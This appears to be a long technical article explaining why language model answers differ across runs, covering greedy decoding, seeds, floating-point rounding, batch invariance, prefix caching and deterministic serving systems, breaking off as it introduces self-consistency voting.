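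Greedy decoding can also make answers worse, especially in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Once a passage has appeared in the text, the model often becomes more likely to write it again. A random draw may break the pattern, but greedy decoding always picks the likeliest word, so the model can repeat itself until it reaches its length limit. In its instructions for the Qwen3 models, released in 2025, Alibaba tells users not to use greedy decoding when the model reasons at length, because it can reduce quality and cause endless repetition. In its Gemini 3 developer guide from the same year, Google recommends leaving the temperature at 1 and warns that lower values can cause looping or weaker results on complex reasoning. Neither company published measurements with its recommendation, but both have little reason to exaggerate the problem. Grover's questions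 were unlikely to reveal this problem because the models had to reply with a single number.

Sampling from the whole vocabulary is also risky. Grover cites earlier research by Holtzman and colleagues, who found that it occasionally picks a very unlikely token and derails the text. Developers have usually dealt with this by limiting which tokens can be picked. A setting called top-k allows only the *k* most likely tokens, and top-p allows only the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. When *k* is 1, top-k sampling is the same as greedy decoding.

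### A fixed seed

A developer who wants repeatable answers without greedy decoding can keep the random draw and fix the seed. The simplest way to draw a token is to lay the options end to end on a line from 0 to 1. In the lease example, "Yes" covers 0 to 0.40, "Before" covers 0.40 to 0.75 and "No" covers 0.75 to 1. The program generates a random number and picks the token whose range contains it. If a seed produces 0.63 as its first number, every run with that seed opens with "Before".

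Another seed might have produced 0.12, and the tenant would have been told to sign every time. Across all possible seeds, 60% lead to advice not to sign and 40% to advice to sign. In this example, a fixed seed is therefore more likely than greedy decoding to give the model's more common recommendation, but the developer is still keeping the result of one arbitrary draw. If the service uses one seed for everybody, all tenants who send this exact question get the same recommendation. If it assigns each user a seed, 40% of them will be told to sign every time they ask, and the advice will seem consistent to each of them.

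Researchers often use seeds for the opposite purpose, to measure how much results vary. In *3DCodeBench*, Gao, Shu and colleagues (2026) asked models to write programs that build three-dimensional objects, and ran several Gemini models with the seeds 0, 1 and 2. In one setting, an average of 75.8% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs ran successfully, with a standard deviation of 3.1 percentage points across the three seeds. A developer who had fixed one of these seeds would not have seen that variation.

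### Changing the question slightly

Rewording a question changes the scores of the possible next words, and greedy decoding can turn a small change in scores into a complete reversal of the advice. Suppose that "Should I sign this lease?" gives the probabilities above, while "Is it a good idea to sign this lease?" moves "Yes" from 0.40 to 0.37 and "Before" from 0.35 to 0.38. With sampling, the share of answers advising against signing rises only from 60% to 63%, but the greedy answer changes from always "sign" to always "do not sign".

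A fixed seed has a related weakness, because the random number stays at 0.63 while the boundaries on the line move with the probabilities. If rewording the question shrinks the stretch for "Before" so that it ends at 0.62, the same number falls on "No". The recommendation would stay the same in that case, but it would reverse if the rewording extended "Yes" past 0.63.

Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, measured how much a model's stated preferences change when the request changes. They described a traveler's age, education and departure airport to nine open models and asked for the probability that this person would fly to each of 300 American airports. They repeated each request up to 20 times at a temperature of 0.2. For their main model, the five most likely destinations soon stopped changing as answers accumulated.

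Changing the traveler's description or circumstances made more of a difference. Huang and colleagues compared the resulting distributions by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they overlap less. These changes gave divergences of 0.13 to 0.33. Switching between Llama models of different sizes gave 0.36 to 0.50, and the models seldom agreed on the top five destinations. Huang and colleagues report that these patterns also held under greedy decoding, as expected, since it removes the random draw but doesn't change the scores the model draws from.

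Some of these changes are appropriate, since a student and a retired engineer may well want to fly to different places. The models were also predicting what travelers would choose, not advising them. But greedy decoding can't distinguish relevant changes in the question from irrelevant ones. When two words are almost equally likely, adding that the tenant has lost her job could change the answer, but so could adding "please". The differences between Llama models also suggest that a greedy answer may change when the provider next upgrades the model.

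### What providers still allow

Most of this assumes that a developer can choose greedy decoding or a seed, but developers can no longer do so with a growing number of commercial models. OpenAI's o1 was an early case because its temperature was fixed. According to the company's December 2025 guide to GPT-5.2, developers could set that model's temperature only if they switched its reasoning off.

Anthropic has gone further by phasing out the temperature, top-p and top-k settings. In 2025, developers could still set either temperature or top-p for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but not both. Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, rejects requests that change any of the three from its default. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* record the same restriction for Opus 4.8 in May and Sonnet 5 in June, and warn that these settings can cause errors on Haiku 5.5, released in October. According to Anthropic's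 *Model deprecations*, the API version dated 21 October 2026 removes all three settings for every model. Older models are a partial exception because developers can still call them through earlier API versions, and a November release note mentions requests to Claude Sonnet 4.6 that set a temperature.

Top-k is gone as well, so a developer can't get greedy decoding by setting *k* to 1 either. Anthropic recommends steering the model through the wording of the request instead. A clear instruction may make one recommendation much more likely, but the model still draws each word at random. Claude Opus 5.5, which changed some of its verdicts in Suzuki's test, is one of the models that a developer can't run at temperature zero.

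Only some models accept a seed. Gao and colleagues set a temperature and a seed for the Gemini models in their benchmark. They report that Anthropic's API accepts no seed when Claude sets the length of its own reasoning, which newer Claude models do by default or always. When OpenAI introduced a seed setting in November 2023, it promised a best effort to repeat the answer but no guarantee. It also began to return a code identifying the server configuration, so that developers could see when its systems had changed. Google's documentation for its Vertex AI platform has described its seed setting similarly. The developers' guide *Opus 4.7 Breaking Changes, Bedrock GA & Vision Guide* (2026) reports Anthropic as saying that temperature zero never guaranteed identical outputs.

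A developer may also believe that greedy decoding is on when it isn't. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, ignores a temperature set for Claude Opus 4.7 instead of returning an error, so the request succeeds and the answer is an ordinary sample. Agno, a software library for building AI agents, checked whether the developer had set a temperature by testing whether the value counted as "true", but the Python programming language counts zero as "false". Agno's *Honor temperature=0 on Claude for deterministic output* (2026) explains that the library therefore dropped an explicit zero without warning, and Claude ran at its default temperature, close to 1. A single test answer would not have revealed the error.

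## Why can answers differ even at temperature zero?

Even when a model still allows greedy decoding and the developer has checked that it is on, the same request often produces different answers on a shared server. The computer rounds the numbers it works with, and the rounding can depend on how many other people are using the server at the time.

### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store fractional numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent for the scale. This lets one format hold both very large and very small numbers, but the computer has to round off any digits that don't fit. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) illustrates this with a decimal format with room for three digits. Adding 23.4 to 1230 should give 1253.4, but in this format the sum is rounded to 1250.

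Rounding makes the result of a long sum depend on the order of the additions. In the same three-digit format, take 1230 + 4 + 4. Working from left to right, 1230 + 4 is 1234, which rounds to 1230, and adding the other 4 gives 1230 again. If the computer adds the two fours first, it gets 8, and 1230 + 8 is 1238, which rounds to 1240. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative, meaning that (*a* + *b*) + *c* need not equal *a* + (*b* + *c*).

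Language models commonly run in a 16-bit format called BF16, in which the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, and the total rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 1 and 0.0016 first, the result rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 still leaves it at 1. In the 32-bit format FP32, which keeps many more digits, both orders give the same total.

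A model computes an enormous number of such sums to score the possible next tokens, and many of them have thousands of terms. A rounding difference in one sum carries into later sums and can slightly change the final scores.

### From a busy server to a different token

If the computer always added the numbers in the same order, it would make the same rounding errors and give the same answer. According to a popular explanation, the order varies because large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have many cores working in parallel. If each core adds its share to a running total as soon as it finishes, the order depends on which core finishes first. Yuan and colleagues give this explanation, and Thinking Machines quotes their passage to disagree with it.

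Some GPU routines add numbers in the order they arrive, so their results can change from run to run. But the forward pass, the computation that turns the text so far into scores for the next token, normally uses none of these routines. There are usually enough separate sums that each core can compute whole ones. When several cores have to share a sum, the routine can combine their partial results in a fixed order with almost no loss of speed. Thinking Machines shows that a GPU can multiply the same two large matrices 1,000 times and get bit-for-bit identical results. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, found the same with whole models. They ran each text through the model twice, by itself, and no token changed in any valid run. The cores were working in parallel both times, so a random finishing order can't be what changes the answers.

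Thinking Machines traces the variation to the batch, the group of users' requests that a server processes together. Batches are larger when the server is busy, and their size affects how the GPU routines divide up their sums. A large batch has enough complete sums to keep every core busy. With a small one, many cores would sit idle, so the software may switch to a routine that splits each long sum across several cores and then adds up the partial results. This is faster, but it groups the numbers differently and therefore rounds them differently, just as adding the two fours to each other first gave a different total from adding them to 1230 one at a time.

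A server that receives exactly the same set of requests twice will give the same answers twice. But a user controls only her own request and can't see how many others arrive with it, so to her the answer seems to change for no reason. The server lacks batch invariance, meaning that a request's numerical result doesn't depend on how many other requests share its batch. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM-42* that the other requests matter only because they change how the computer carries out the sums; no text leaks from one user's request into another's answer. Hydari and Iqbal qualify this for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialized parts of the network, because this routing can also interact with what else is in the batch.

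A larger batch doesn't necessarily make a larger difference. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test of one prompt on the open model Qwen3-8B, run alone, in batches of 8, 32 and 128 copies, and among 128 mixed requests. Only the batch of eight produced a different text, starting at token 58. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that text length also matters. With texts of 384 tokens, putting a small Qwen model's requests in batches of 8 or 16 changed the gap between its two highest scores at more than half of the steps. With texts of 512 tokens, batching changed nothing at any size they tried. A developer who tested only at 512 tokens would wrongly conclude that the model always repeats itself. On Apple's graphics chips, the same kind of operation gave identical results whatever the batch size, so the effect of batch size comes from how programmers have written the routines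 and is not an unavoidable result of rounding.

Most of these small changes have no effect on the text, because greedy decoding always picks the token with the highest score. A token flips when the two highest scores are so close that the change reverses their order. Yuan and colleagues show two runs that produced the same text until the next word could be "know" or "have". In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. By the softmax formula, the gap between the two scores was about 0.125 in the first run and almost zero in the second. A single rounding step could account for that difference, since neighboring BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart.

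Such flips are rare at any one token. In *MarginGate*, Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) compared answers produced in batches of various sizes with a fixed reference. Across five open models, 0.3% to 1.3% of tokens flipped, counting only the part of each answer before the texts diverged. For Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems, the rate was 0.48%, or about one token in 208. An answer of a few hundred tokens therefore has a good chance of containing at least one flip.

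Chu and colleagues found no build-up of rounding errors in the models' stored internal values over a long answer, although Yuan and colleagues describe the errors as building up. The error stayed at about the same low level until the first flipped token, when it jumped to at least 41 times that level in Llama-3.1-8B. A long answer is more likely to change mainly because it contains more near-ties between tokens.

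### After the first different token

Once two runs choose different tokens, their inputs differ as well as their rounding, and the rest of their answers can differ as much as answers to two different prompts.

Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, each 1,000 tokens long. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens, which ended partway through the sentence about his birth, after "May 11, 1918, in". Next, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The 992 split further at later points where the top candidates for the next token were nearly tied. When Thinking Machines repeated the experiment using routines whose results don't depend on the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical, which is strong evidence that the batch had caused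 the variation.

The most common text appeared 78 times, so two people who sent this request would have had less than an 8% chance of getting the same text. But both versions of the sentence are true, because Queens is part of New York City. If we count only whether the answer names Queens at this point, two answers agree 98.4% of the time.

The split of 992 to eight is also weak evidence of how strongly the model favored one continuation over the other. With ordinary sampling, the share of answers that take each branch estimates the probability the model gave it. With greedy decoding, the share depends on how often the server's traffic produced batches in which that branch scored higher. The two continuations may have been almost exactly tied, even though one appeared in more than 99% of the answers.

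Gond and colleagues measured how quickly texts separate after a flip. They ran 350 real chat requests through Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, then again with six requests arriving per second, and fixed every answer at 512 tokens. Typically, the first few hundred tokens matched exactly, and some answers matched all the way through. But after the first difference, most pairs had almost no matching tokens before the next difference. This doesn't show that the content changed, because the measure compares tokens position by position, and one extra word can put the rest of a sentence out of step even if the meaning is the same.

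Reasoning models have more opportunities to diverge because they write so much before they answer, and Yuan and colleagues found that their two most likely next tokens are often nearly tied. They ran several models with greedy decoding in 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes. On a set of competition mathematics problems in BF16, the accuracy of a small DeepSeek reasoning model varied with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, and the length of its answer to the same problem varied by about 9,200 tokens. For an ordinary Qwen model of similar size, the figures were 1.7 points and 211 tokens, although they limited its answers to 2,048 tokens, compared with 32,768 for the reasoning model. In FP32, neither model's accuracy or answer lengths varied between set-ups.

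A provider can also change a model's answers by changing the number format. Du and Khan (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran six open models in two 16-bit formats, BF16 and FP16, on the same hardware. Depending on the model and the test, between 49% and 100% of prompts produced different text in the two formats.

### Reused computation and compressed models

A request can also get a different answer when it is the only one on the server, because servers save work by reusing earlier results. For every token it reads, a model computes internal values that it uses to process later tokens. If a new request begins with the same text as an earlier one, such as the provider's standard instructions or the conversation so far, the server can reuse the stored values for that text, a technique called prefix caching. This would make no difference if the arithmetic were exact.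 But computers round numbers as they calculate, and a server that reuses stored values processes fewer tokens at a time, so it may add the numbers in a different order and get a slightly different result.

*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) isolates the effect of prefix caching. The researchers used greedy decoding, fixed the seed and sent requests one at a time, so no two shared a batch. The models worked through 80 tasks that required calling software tools over several turns, with about ten requests per task. With prefix caching off, a second run reproduced the first exactly in all ten combinations of model, software and number format, across 277,280 tokens. With caching on, between 36% and 91% of the tasks took a different course than with it off, depending on the combination.

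The effect was larger in quantized models, whose weights (the numbers learned in training) are rounded to fewer bits to save memory. The table shows how often prefix caching changed the output of one model, Qwen2.5-7B. The tasks are the ones above, with results averaged over ten random orders, and the single questions are school mathematics problems.

| Weights | Tasks that changed | Single questions that changed |
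|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 37.4% | 3.5% |
| 8-bit | 59.5% | 44.5% |
| 4-bit | 82.5% | 45.4% |
| 3-bit | 77.1% | 48.0% |

Quantization might cause this rise by bringing the top two scores closer together, which would create more near-ties, or by making the numerical disturbance larger. Near-ties were only about 1.2 times as common in the 3-bit version as in the 16-bit version, but the average change that caching made to the gap between the top two scores was 4.9 times as large. The researchers then converted the 4-bit weights back to a 16-bit format, which kept their rounded values but ran them through the 16-bit routines. The share of changed tasks fell from 82% to 33%, close to the level of the original 16-bit model. Most of the rise therefore comes from the arithmetic that the software uses for quantized weights, not from the weights' lost precision. The researchers tested only llama.cpp,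 a program many people use to run models on their own computers, and other software may behave differently.

Caching, like batching, makes the answer depend on something outside the request, because the contents of the cache ordinarily depend on what the server has processed before. When the researchers reset the cache to a known state before each run, the answers repeated exactly, both with stored values and without them, but the answers with stored values still differed from those without. By default, llama.cpp also keeps a second store of whole earlier conversations. With this store on, the answers to 31 of the 80 tasks changed when the researchers ran the set again, compared with one when it was off.

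Asking again may itself change the answer. The first time a user sends a question, the server computes the values for it, and the second time it may reuse the stored values. The study tested fairly small models on a single consumer graphics card, so it doesn't show how often this happens on a large commercial service.

An earlier study, Chodavarapu and Xu's *The Illusion of Equivalence* (2026), compared generation with and without cached values in FP16, using three models and grade-school mathematics. The texts diverged every time, and switching to FP32 stopped the answers from flipping. They also reported higher accuracy with caching in eight of nine conditions, which would mean that caching shifts accuracy in a consistent direction. *Same Request, Different Answer* doesn't confirm this. In 1,300 comparisons on similar questions, 13 answers were right only with caching and seven only without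 it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On that evidence, caching makes individual answers less repeatable but doesn't make them worse on average.

### When a flip reverses the advice

Most differences are only in wording. In Suzuki's test of an open model at temperature zero, batching changed the text on most prompts but the verdict on only a few. In the 1,300 comparisons of cached and uncached answers, about 515 pairs differed in wording, and in 20 of those one answer was right and the other wrong. Automatic counts can exaggerate the problem. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) checked 63 cases that a scoring program had flagged as possible changes in a small model's decision under a different batch, and found that only 17 were real.

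A flip is more likely to reverse advice when the two recommendations are nearly tied at the token that decides between them. The softmax formula converts the gap between two scores into probabilities, which gives a rough idea of how close the scores have to be. The percentages below assume a temperature of 1 and only two possible tokens.

| Gap between the scores | Probabilities | What the studies measured |
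|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 51% and 49% | In FP16, batching flipped no token with a larger gap |
| 0.375 | 59% and 41% | In BF16, 99.9% of the changes from batching were no larger than this |
| 1 | 73% and 27% | In a 4-bit model, caching flipped 4 of 629 tokens with gaps between 1 and 3 |
| 3 | 95% and 5% | In the same 4-bit model, caching flipped none of 8,038 tokens with larger gaps |

The first two rows come from Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, who used a very small Qwen model, and the last two come from *Same Request, Different Answer*, so the figures won't transfer exactly to other systems. They do suggest that an answer will stay the same when the model clearly favors it. If a model gives "repay the loan" 99% and "keep the savings" 1% at the deciding token, a rounding difference won't change which one it picks.

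The answer in the lease example is less stable. "Yes" had a probability of 0.40 and "Before" had 0.35, a gap of about 0.13 in log-probability. Batching in FP16 probably wouldn't reverse their order, but some of the changes measured in BF16 were large enough to do so. A tenant who asked late at night, when the server was quiet, might then be told to sign the lease, and be told not to sign it when asking again the next morning, even with the same model, question and temperature.

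A flip can also reverse the advice when the final verdict is not close, if two harmless-looking words are nearly tied just before one of the forks that Bigelow and colleagues describe. Someone who checked only the gap at the final verdict would then miss that the advice depended on a near-tie several paragraphs earlier.

These mechanisms could explain why GPT-4o contradicted itself on so many legal questions at temperature zero, but nobody outside OpenAI can confirm that they do. To test for batching or caching, a researcher has to hold everything else fixed, as Suzuki did with an open model on his own machine. Customers of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google can't set the batch size, clear the cache or choose the number format, and Hydari and Iqbal note that a seed usually can't remove this variation from a managed service. The providers may also have spread the requests across different hardware,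 or changed the software during the study. It is therefore hard to tell why Claude 3.5 gave conflicting answers on far fewer questions than GPT-4o. It may have favored one answer more clearly, or its servers may just have varied less.

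## What does it take to make served answers repeat exactly?

If a server processed each request separately, other people's traffic could no longer change the arithmetic. But large models are affordable to run mainly because each pass through the GPU serves a batch of requests, and Gond and colleagues warn that giving up batching would severely reduce a server's output. Engineers have therefore looked for ways to keep batching and still produce the same answer every time.

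### Fixing the order of every sum

Thinking Machines proposes rewriting the GPU routines so that they add each set of numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. Most routines need no change because they treat each number separately. Only normalization, matrix multiplication and attention add up many numbers.

Normalization keeps the numbers that represent a token at a manageable size. The common version, RMSNorm, divides each number by the root mean square of the token's whole list and multiplies it by a learned weight *w*ᵢ:

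$$y_i = w_i \, \frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} x_j^2}}$$

The order of addition stays fixed if one GPU core adds up a token's whole list, even when there are more tokens than cores and each core works through several lists in turn. If there are fewer tokens than cores, standard software splits each list among several cores, which changes the order. The simplest batch-invariant version leaves the spare cores idle instead, which loses little time because a small batch is quick to process anyway.

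In matrix multiplication, every number in the result is a sum of products. The GPU divides the grid of results into rectangular tiles and gives each core a tile. Standard software chooses the tile size, the hardware instruction and any splitting of the sums to suit the batch, and each choice can change the order of addition. The batch-invariant version uses the same tile size, instruction and splitting for every batch. Thinking Machines' version ran about 20% slower than Nvidia's standard library. Gond and colleagues tested the same routines on a matrix from Llama-3.1-8B and measured a peak speed 63% lower.

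Attention is harder to make repeatable. It adds up information from all the earlier tokens, weighted by relevance, so the sum gets longer as the conversation does. The order of addition has to stay the same even though the server may process a long text in several pieces or reuse stored values for part of it. Suppose the software adds 32 tokens at a time. A text of 128 tokens fills four blocks. If 80 of those tokens are already stored and the software handles the 48 new ones separately, it needs three blocks for the old tokens and two for the new, which groups the numbers differently. Thinking Machines avoids this by storing the new values first and then treating all 128 tokens as one sequence.

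While a model is writing, each request adds one token at a time, so most cores would be idle unless they shared the long sum over earlier tokens. To group that sum the same way every time, the software needs splits of a fixed size. Standard software instead chooses the number of splits and makes them equal. Even if it always used four, the grouping would depend on the length of the text. The 1,000th token's sum would be grouped as four splits of 250 if the model was writing that token, but as 300, 300, 300 and 100 if the server processed it as part of a 1,200-token prompt. With a fixed size of 256, the groups are 256, 256, 256 and 232 in both cases, because a longer text adds splits at the end without moving the earlier boundaries.

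The server also has to cut prompts at these boundaries. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives an example from SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. Two prompts of 6,000 tokens arrive, and the server reads up to 8,192 tokens at a time. Normally it would read the whole first prompt and 2,192 tokens of the second. With splits of 2,048 tokens, the second prompt would be cut 144 tokens into a split, and the position of that cut would depend on the length of another user's prompt. SGLang's deterministic mode stops at the end of the last complete split and leaves the rest for the next round.

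These changes are enough for greedy decoding. With sampling, each request must also get the same random numbers every time, wherever it sits in the batch. SGLang computes random noise from the request's own seed, adds it to the tokens' scores and picks the token with the highest total. The noise follows the Gumbel distribution, so each token is chosen with exactly its softmax probability. A developer can therefore sample at any temperature and still repeat an answer exactly by sending the same seed.

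### What it costs

Thinking Machines timed 1,000 short requests to the model Qwen3-8B using vLLM, another open-source serving program. The requests took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant routines and 42 seconds after some work on attention. Zhao, Yang and colleagues later tested vLLM's own batch-invariant mode on three much larger models in *CORUN* (2026). The table gives the results of four tests as the extra time needed for the same work.

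| Test | Extra time |
|---|---|
| vLLM, first demonstration by Thinking Machines | 62% |
| SGLang, tested by its developers | 34% on average |
| SGLang, tested by Gond and colleagues | 32% to 56% |
| vLLM, tested by Zhao and colleagues | up to 285% |

The models and workloads differ, so the rows don't show that one program is better than another. The SGLang developers' average also leaves out the slowest of their three attention routines, which took 45% to 55% longer. The 285% figure corresponds to a 74% fall in throughput, the number of tokens a server produces per second. In one test with 32 requests, Zhao and colleagues, who built a competing system, found that generating the next token for each took 19.4 milliseconds normally and 88.4 in batch-invariant mode. Matrix multiplication accounted for most of the increase.

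On a busy server, users can wait much longer than you would expect from these figures, because slower processing lets a queue build up. When Gond and colleagues sent SGLang 18 requests per second, the median time to a complete answer was 2.8 seconds in normal mode and 10.6 seconds in deterministic mode.

One request for a repeatable answer can also slow down the other requests in its batch. With ten ordinary requests running, Gond and colleagues' server produced 845 tokens per second. Adding an eleventh ordinary request raised this to 931, because larger batches use the GPU more efficiently. When the eleventh request needed a deterministic answer instead, the whole batch had to use the slower routines, and throughput was 56% lower, at about 415 tokens per second.

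Whether exact repetition is worth slower answers depends on how much the wording matters. In Suzuki's test of an open model, batching often changed the text but seldom the recommendation. A service that only needs its recommendations to stay the same would slow down every answer to prevent a fairly rare reversal.

### Checking the tokens afterward

Microsoft Research released LLM-42, a system by Gond and colleagues, in January 2026. It lets the server generate text at full speed and checks the text before the user sees it. If a user asks about repaying a loan, for example, the server might check the answer four tokens at a time.

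1. The server reads the question without mixing it with other requests, which gives a repeatable first token, "You".
2. It generates the next three tokens in the ordinary shared batch: "should", "repay" and "the".
3. It runs these four tokens through the model again in a single pass that always has the same size. The pass computes which token should follow "You", which should follow "You should", and so on. Its answers to those two are "should" and "keep".
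4. The server releases "should", because both computations agree on it. It then releases "keep", discards "repay" and "the", and continues from "You should keep".

If all three tokens had matched, the server would have released them along with a fourth that the checking pass computed. Every pass adds at least one token, so the answer can't get stuck.

The checking pass is repeatable because most GPU routines add numbers in the same order whenever the input has the same size. The server also replaces the fast computation's stored values with those from the checking pass, since small differences could change later tokens. "Keep" is not better advice than "repay", because the two tokens were nearly tied and the check only ensures that the server picks the same one every time.

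Checking tokens is faster than generating them because a model can process many existing tokens at once but has to generate new ones one by one. Checking only a few tokens at a time uses the GPU inefficiently, but checking many at a time means discarding more work after a mismatch. In one test, the server had to recompute 6.8% of tokens when it checked 32 at a time and 46.4% when it checked 256. LLM-42 therefore checks short stretches from several requests together.

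When one of the 11 requests needed a deterministic answer, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second, only 2% below normal. The results are less clear when every request needs one. Gond and colleagues found LLM-42 faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in all but one of their workloads, while Zhao and colleagues found it slower than vLLM's. The choice of model may explain part of the difference. Gond and colleagues measured speed only on Llama-3.1-8B, and Zhao and colleagues found that larger models discard more tokens. The share was 18% for Qwen3-8B, 24% for Qwen3-32B and 45% for a mixture-of-experts model about the size of Qwen3-32B, in which a tiny difference can change which part of the network processes a token.

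### Padding every batch to the same size

Zhao and colleagues' system, CoRun, avoids the second computation by keeping batch sizes fixed. It processes each prompt alone, then generates text in batches of 256 places, filling the empty ones with dummy tokens. A request may move to another place when others finish, but this doesn't change its output if the routines are position-invariant, meaning that a token gets the same result anywhere in a batch of a given size. Most standard routines already have this property, so CoRun can keep nearly all of them. It changes how the server splits attention sums and combines results from several GPUs, where position can affect the result.

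In one test, a step took 19.4 milliseconds normally, 88.4 with batch-invariant routines, and 32.6 with CoRun. Across three large models and several workloads, CoRun's throughput was 15% to 324% higher than that of vLLM's batch-invariant mode.

CoRun suits large background jobs better than it suits chatbots. With only one active request, it was slower than the batch-invariant mode when the batch had more than 64 places, because nearly all the work went into dummy tokens. It also makes people wait because it reads prompts one at a time. In one test that began with 256 requests, CoRun generated almost no text for the first 30 seconds.

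Zhao and colleagues checked that answers repeated by running 32 prompts on each model, first individually and then in a batch, and got identical results. They generated at most eight tokens per answer, which may be too few to expose a difference, since Thinking Machines' answers about Richard Feynman first diverged at token 103. But they also compared the probabilities of the chosen tokens, which can reveal differences too small to change the text.

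### Specifying the whole server

A server can have batch-invariant routines and still compute different scores for the same text. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang by varying the other requests in the batch and how the server read the prompt and used stored values. With Llama-3.1-8B and a widely used attention routine, FlashAttention 3, every comparison matched in both programs. The table shows the results for the same routine with another small model, Gemma3-4B. Vosti, their own system, uses a different attention routine.

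| What differed between the two runs | vLLM: matches | SGLang: matches | Vosti: matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other requests in the batch | 193 of 296 | 206 of 296 | 296 of 296 |
| Size of the pieces in which the server read the prompt | 0 of 90 | 70 of 90 | 90 of 90 |
| Whether the server generated the text or read it | 5 of 384 | 5 of 384 | 384 of 384 |
| Reuse of stored values | 11 of 14 | 10 of 14 | 14 of 14 |

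A match required every bit of the scores for the whole vocabulary to be identical, so a mismatch doesn't necessarily change the text the user sees. Some mismatches arose because Gemma3-4B limits some of its attention to the most recent text. Whether the routine applied this limit depended on the length of the longest text in the batch, and this also affected how the routine divided the sums. One user's long conversation could therefore change the arithmetic for another user's short question.

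Qin and colleagues respond with a definition that covers the whole server. If two requests have the same text, the same starting state for sampling, and the same model and server configuration, their scores must be identical at every position that both answers reach, regardless of what else the server was doing.

Vosti meets this definition by choosing its GPU routines before the server starts and never switching between them. It reuses stored values only after checking that the preceding text is exactly the same. A computer-checked proof shows that scheduling and storage never change what the routines receive for a request, and a separate program checks that the routines perform the same operations in the same order. The proof for the main program is about 65,000 lines long, while the program itself is 14,000. It still relies on some unproven parts, including the compiler that turns the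 routines into GPU instructions.

In tests of Vosti on seven models, all 5,488 comparisons matched. It generated text 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic modes. It runs on only one GPU and doesn't support mixture-of-experts models, so it can't yet serve the largest models.

Batch invariance is also easy to lose when programmers replace a routine with a faster one. Bao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *God Does Not Play Dice*, examined published GPU routines that AI systems had written. Of the 83 for which batch size was relevant, 19 violated batch invariance. The usual tests check a routine's speed and whether its results are close enough to correct, so they can miss this fault.

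### Who can turn it on

The server's operator decides whether to use the mode and, according to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, turns it on with a setting when starting the program. vLLM at first supported the mode only on recent Nvidia chips such as the H100, but it now also works on some older Nvidia chips and on hardware from AMD and Intel. According to vLLM, there is also a version for Huawei's Ascend chips. SGLang has a similar setting.

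In 2025, LMSYS recommended SGLang's deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. SGLang's current documentation also lists use in live services. Gond and colleagues wrote in 2026 that deterministic serving was still used mostly for debugging and verification, and suggested that its overhead might be the reason.

Customers of the main commercial services can't count on exact repetition, even where they can set a seed. According to Qin and colleagues, DeepSeek uses batch-invariant routines in the system that trains its V4 model, but this doesn't guarantee that the answers its customers receive will repeat exactly. A company that needs exact repetition can run an open model on machines it controls.

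### What exact repetition is good for

Exact repetition lets a company check what its system did. If a tenant complains about advice she received, the company can rerun the saved request on the same system and see whether it produces the answer in its records. An outside auditor with access to the system could do the same without trusting those records. In *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, Hatta (2026) similarly argues that if anyone can rebuild a model bit for bit from its published ingredients, outsiders can verify that those ingredients produced it.

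Debugging becomes easier too. An engineer who changes one instruction and gets different advice knows that the new instruction caused the difference, because server traffic can no longer affect the reply. Users also benefit, since a couple who ask about their loan separately get the same reply if they use exactly the same words and settings.

Zhao and colleagues' guarantee does not cover changes in hardware, software version, number format or the number of GPUs that share the model. To regenerate an answer years later, a company would have to keep the old model, the old software and suitable chips. If the aim is only to give the same answer again, storing it is much cheaper.

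Even on an unchanged system, the advice may differ if the user rewords the question, has a different conversation history or triggers a search that returns new results. In each case the model receives different text, and a deterministic server guarantees the same answer only for identical text.

Exact repetition is also no evidence that the advice is good. Qin and colleagues point out that a broken server that scored every token zero and always returned the same one would satisfy their definition. A batch-invariant server would settle a near-tie like the one in the lease example the same way every time, but whether it tells every tenant to sign could depend on the tile size its programmers chose.

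## How much stability does a majority vote over samples give?

Customers of a commercial service can't control its servers, and they can set a temperature or a seed on fewer and fewer models. They can still send the same question several times and use the most common answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced this method, called self-consistency, in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They wanted to make answers more accurate, not more repeatable.

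They first showed the model a few worked examples, so that it would write out its reasoning before answering. They then sampled 40 answers to each question at a moderate temperature. A program extracted the conclusion from each answer and returned the most frequent one, ignoring the reasoning behind it. If the extracted conclusions are *a*₁ to *a*ₘ, the vote returns

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$$

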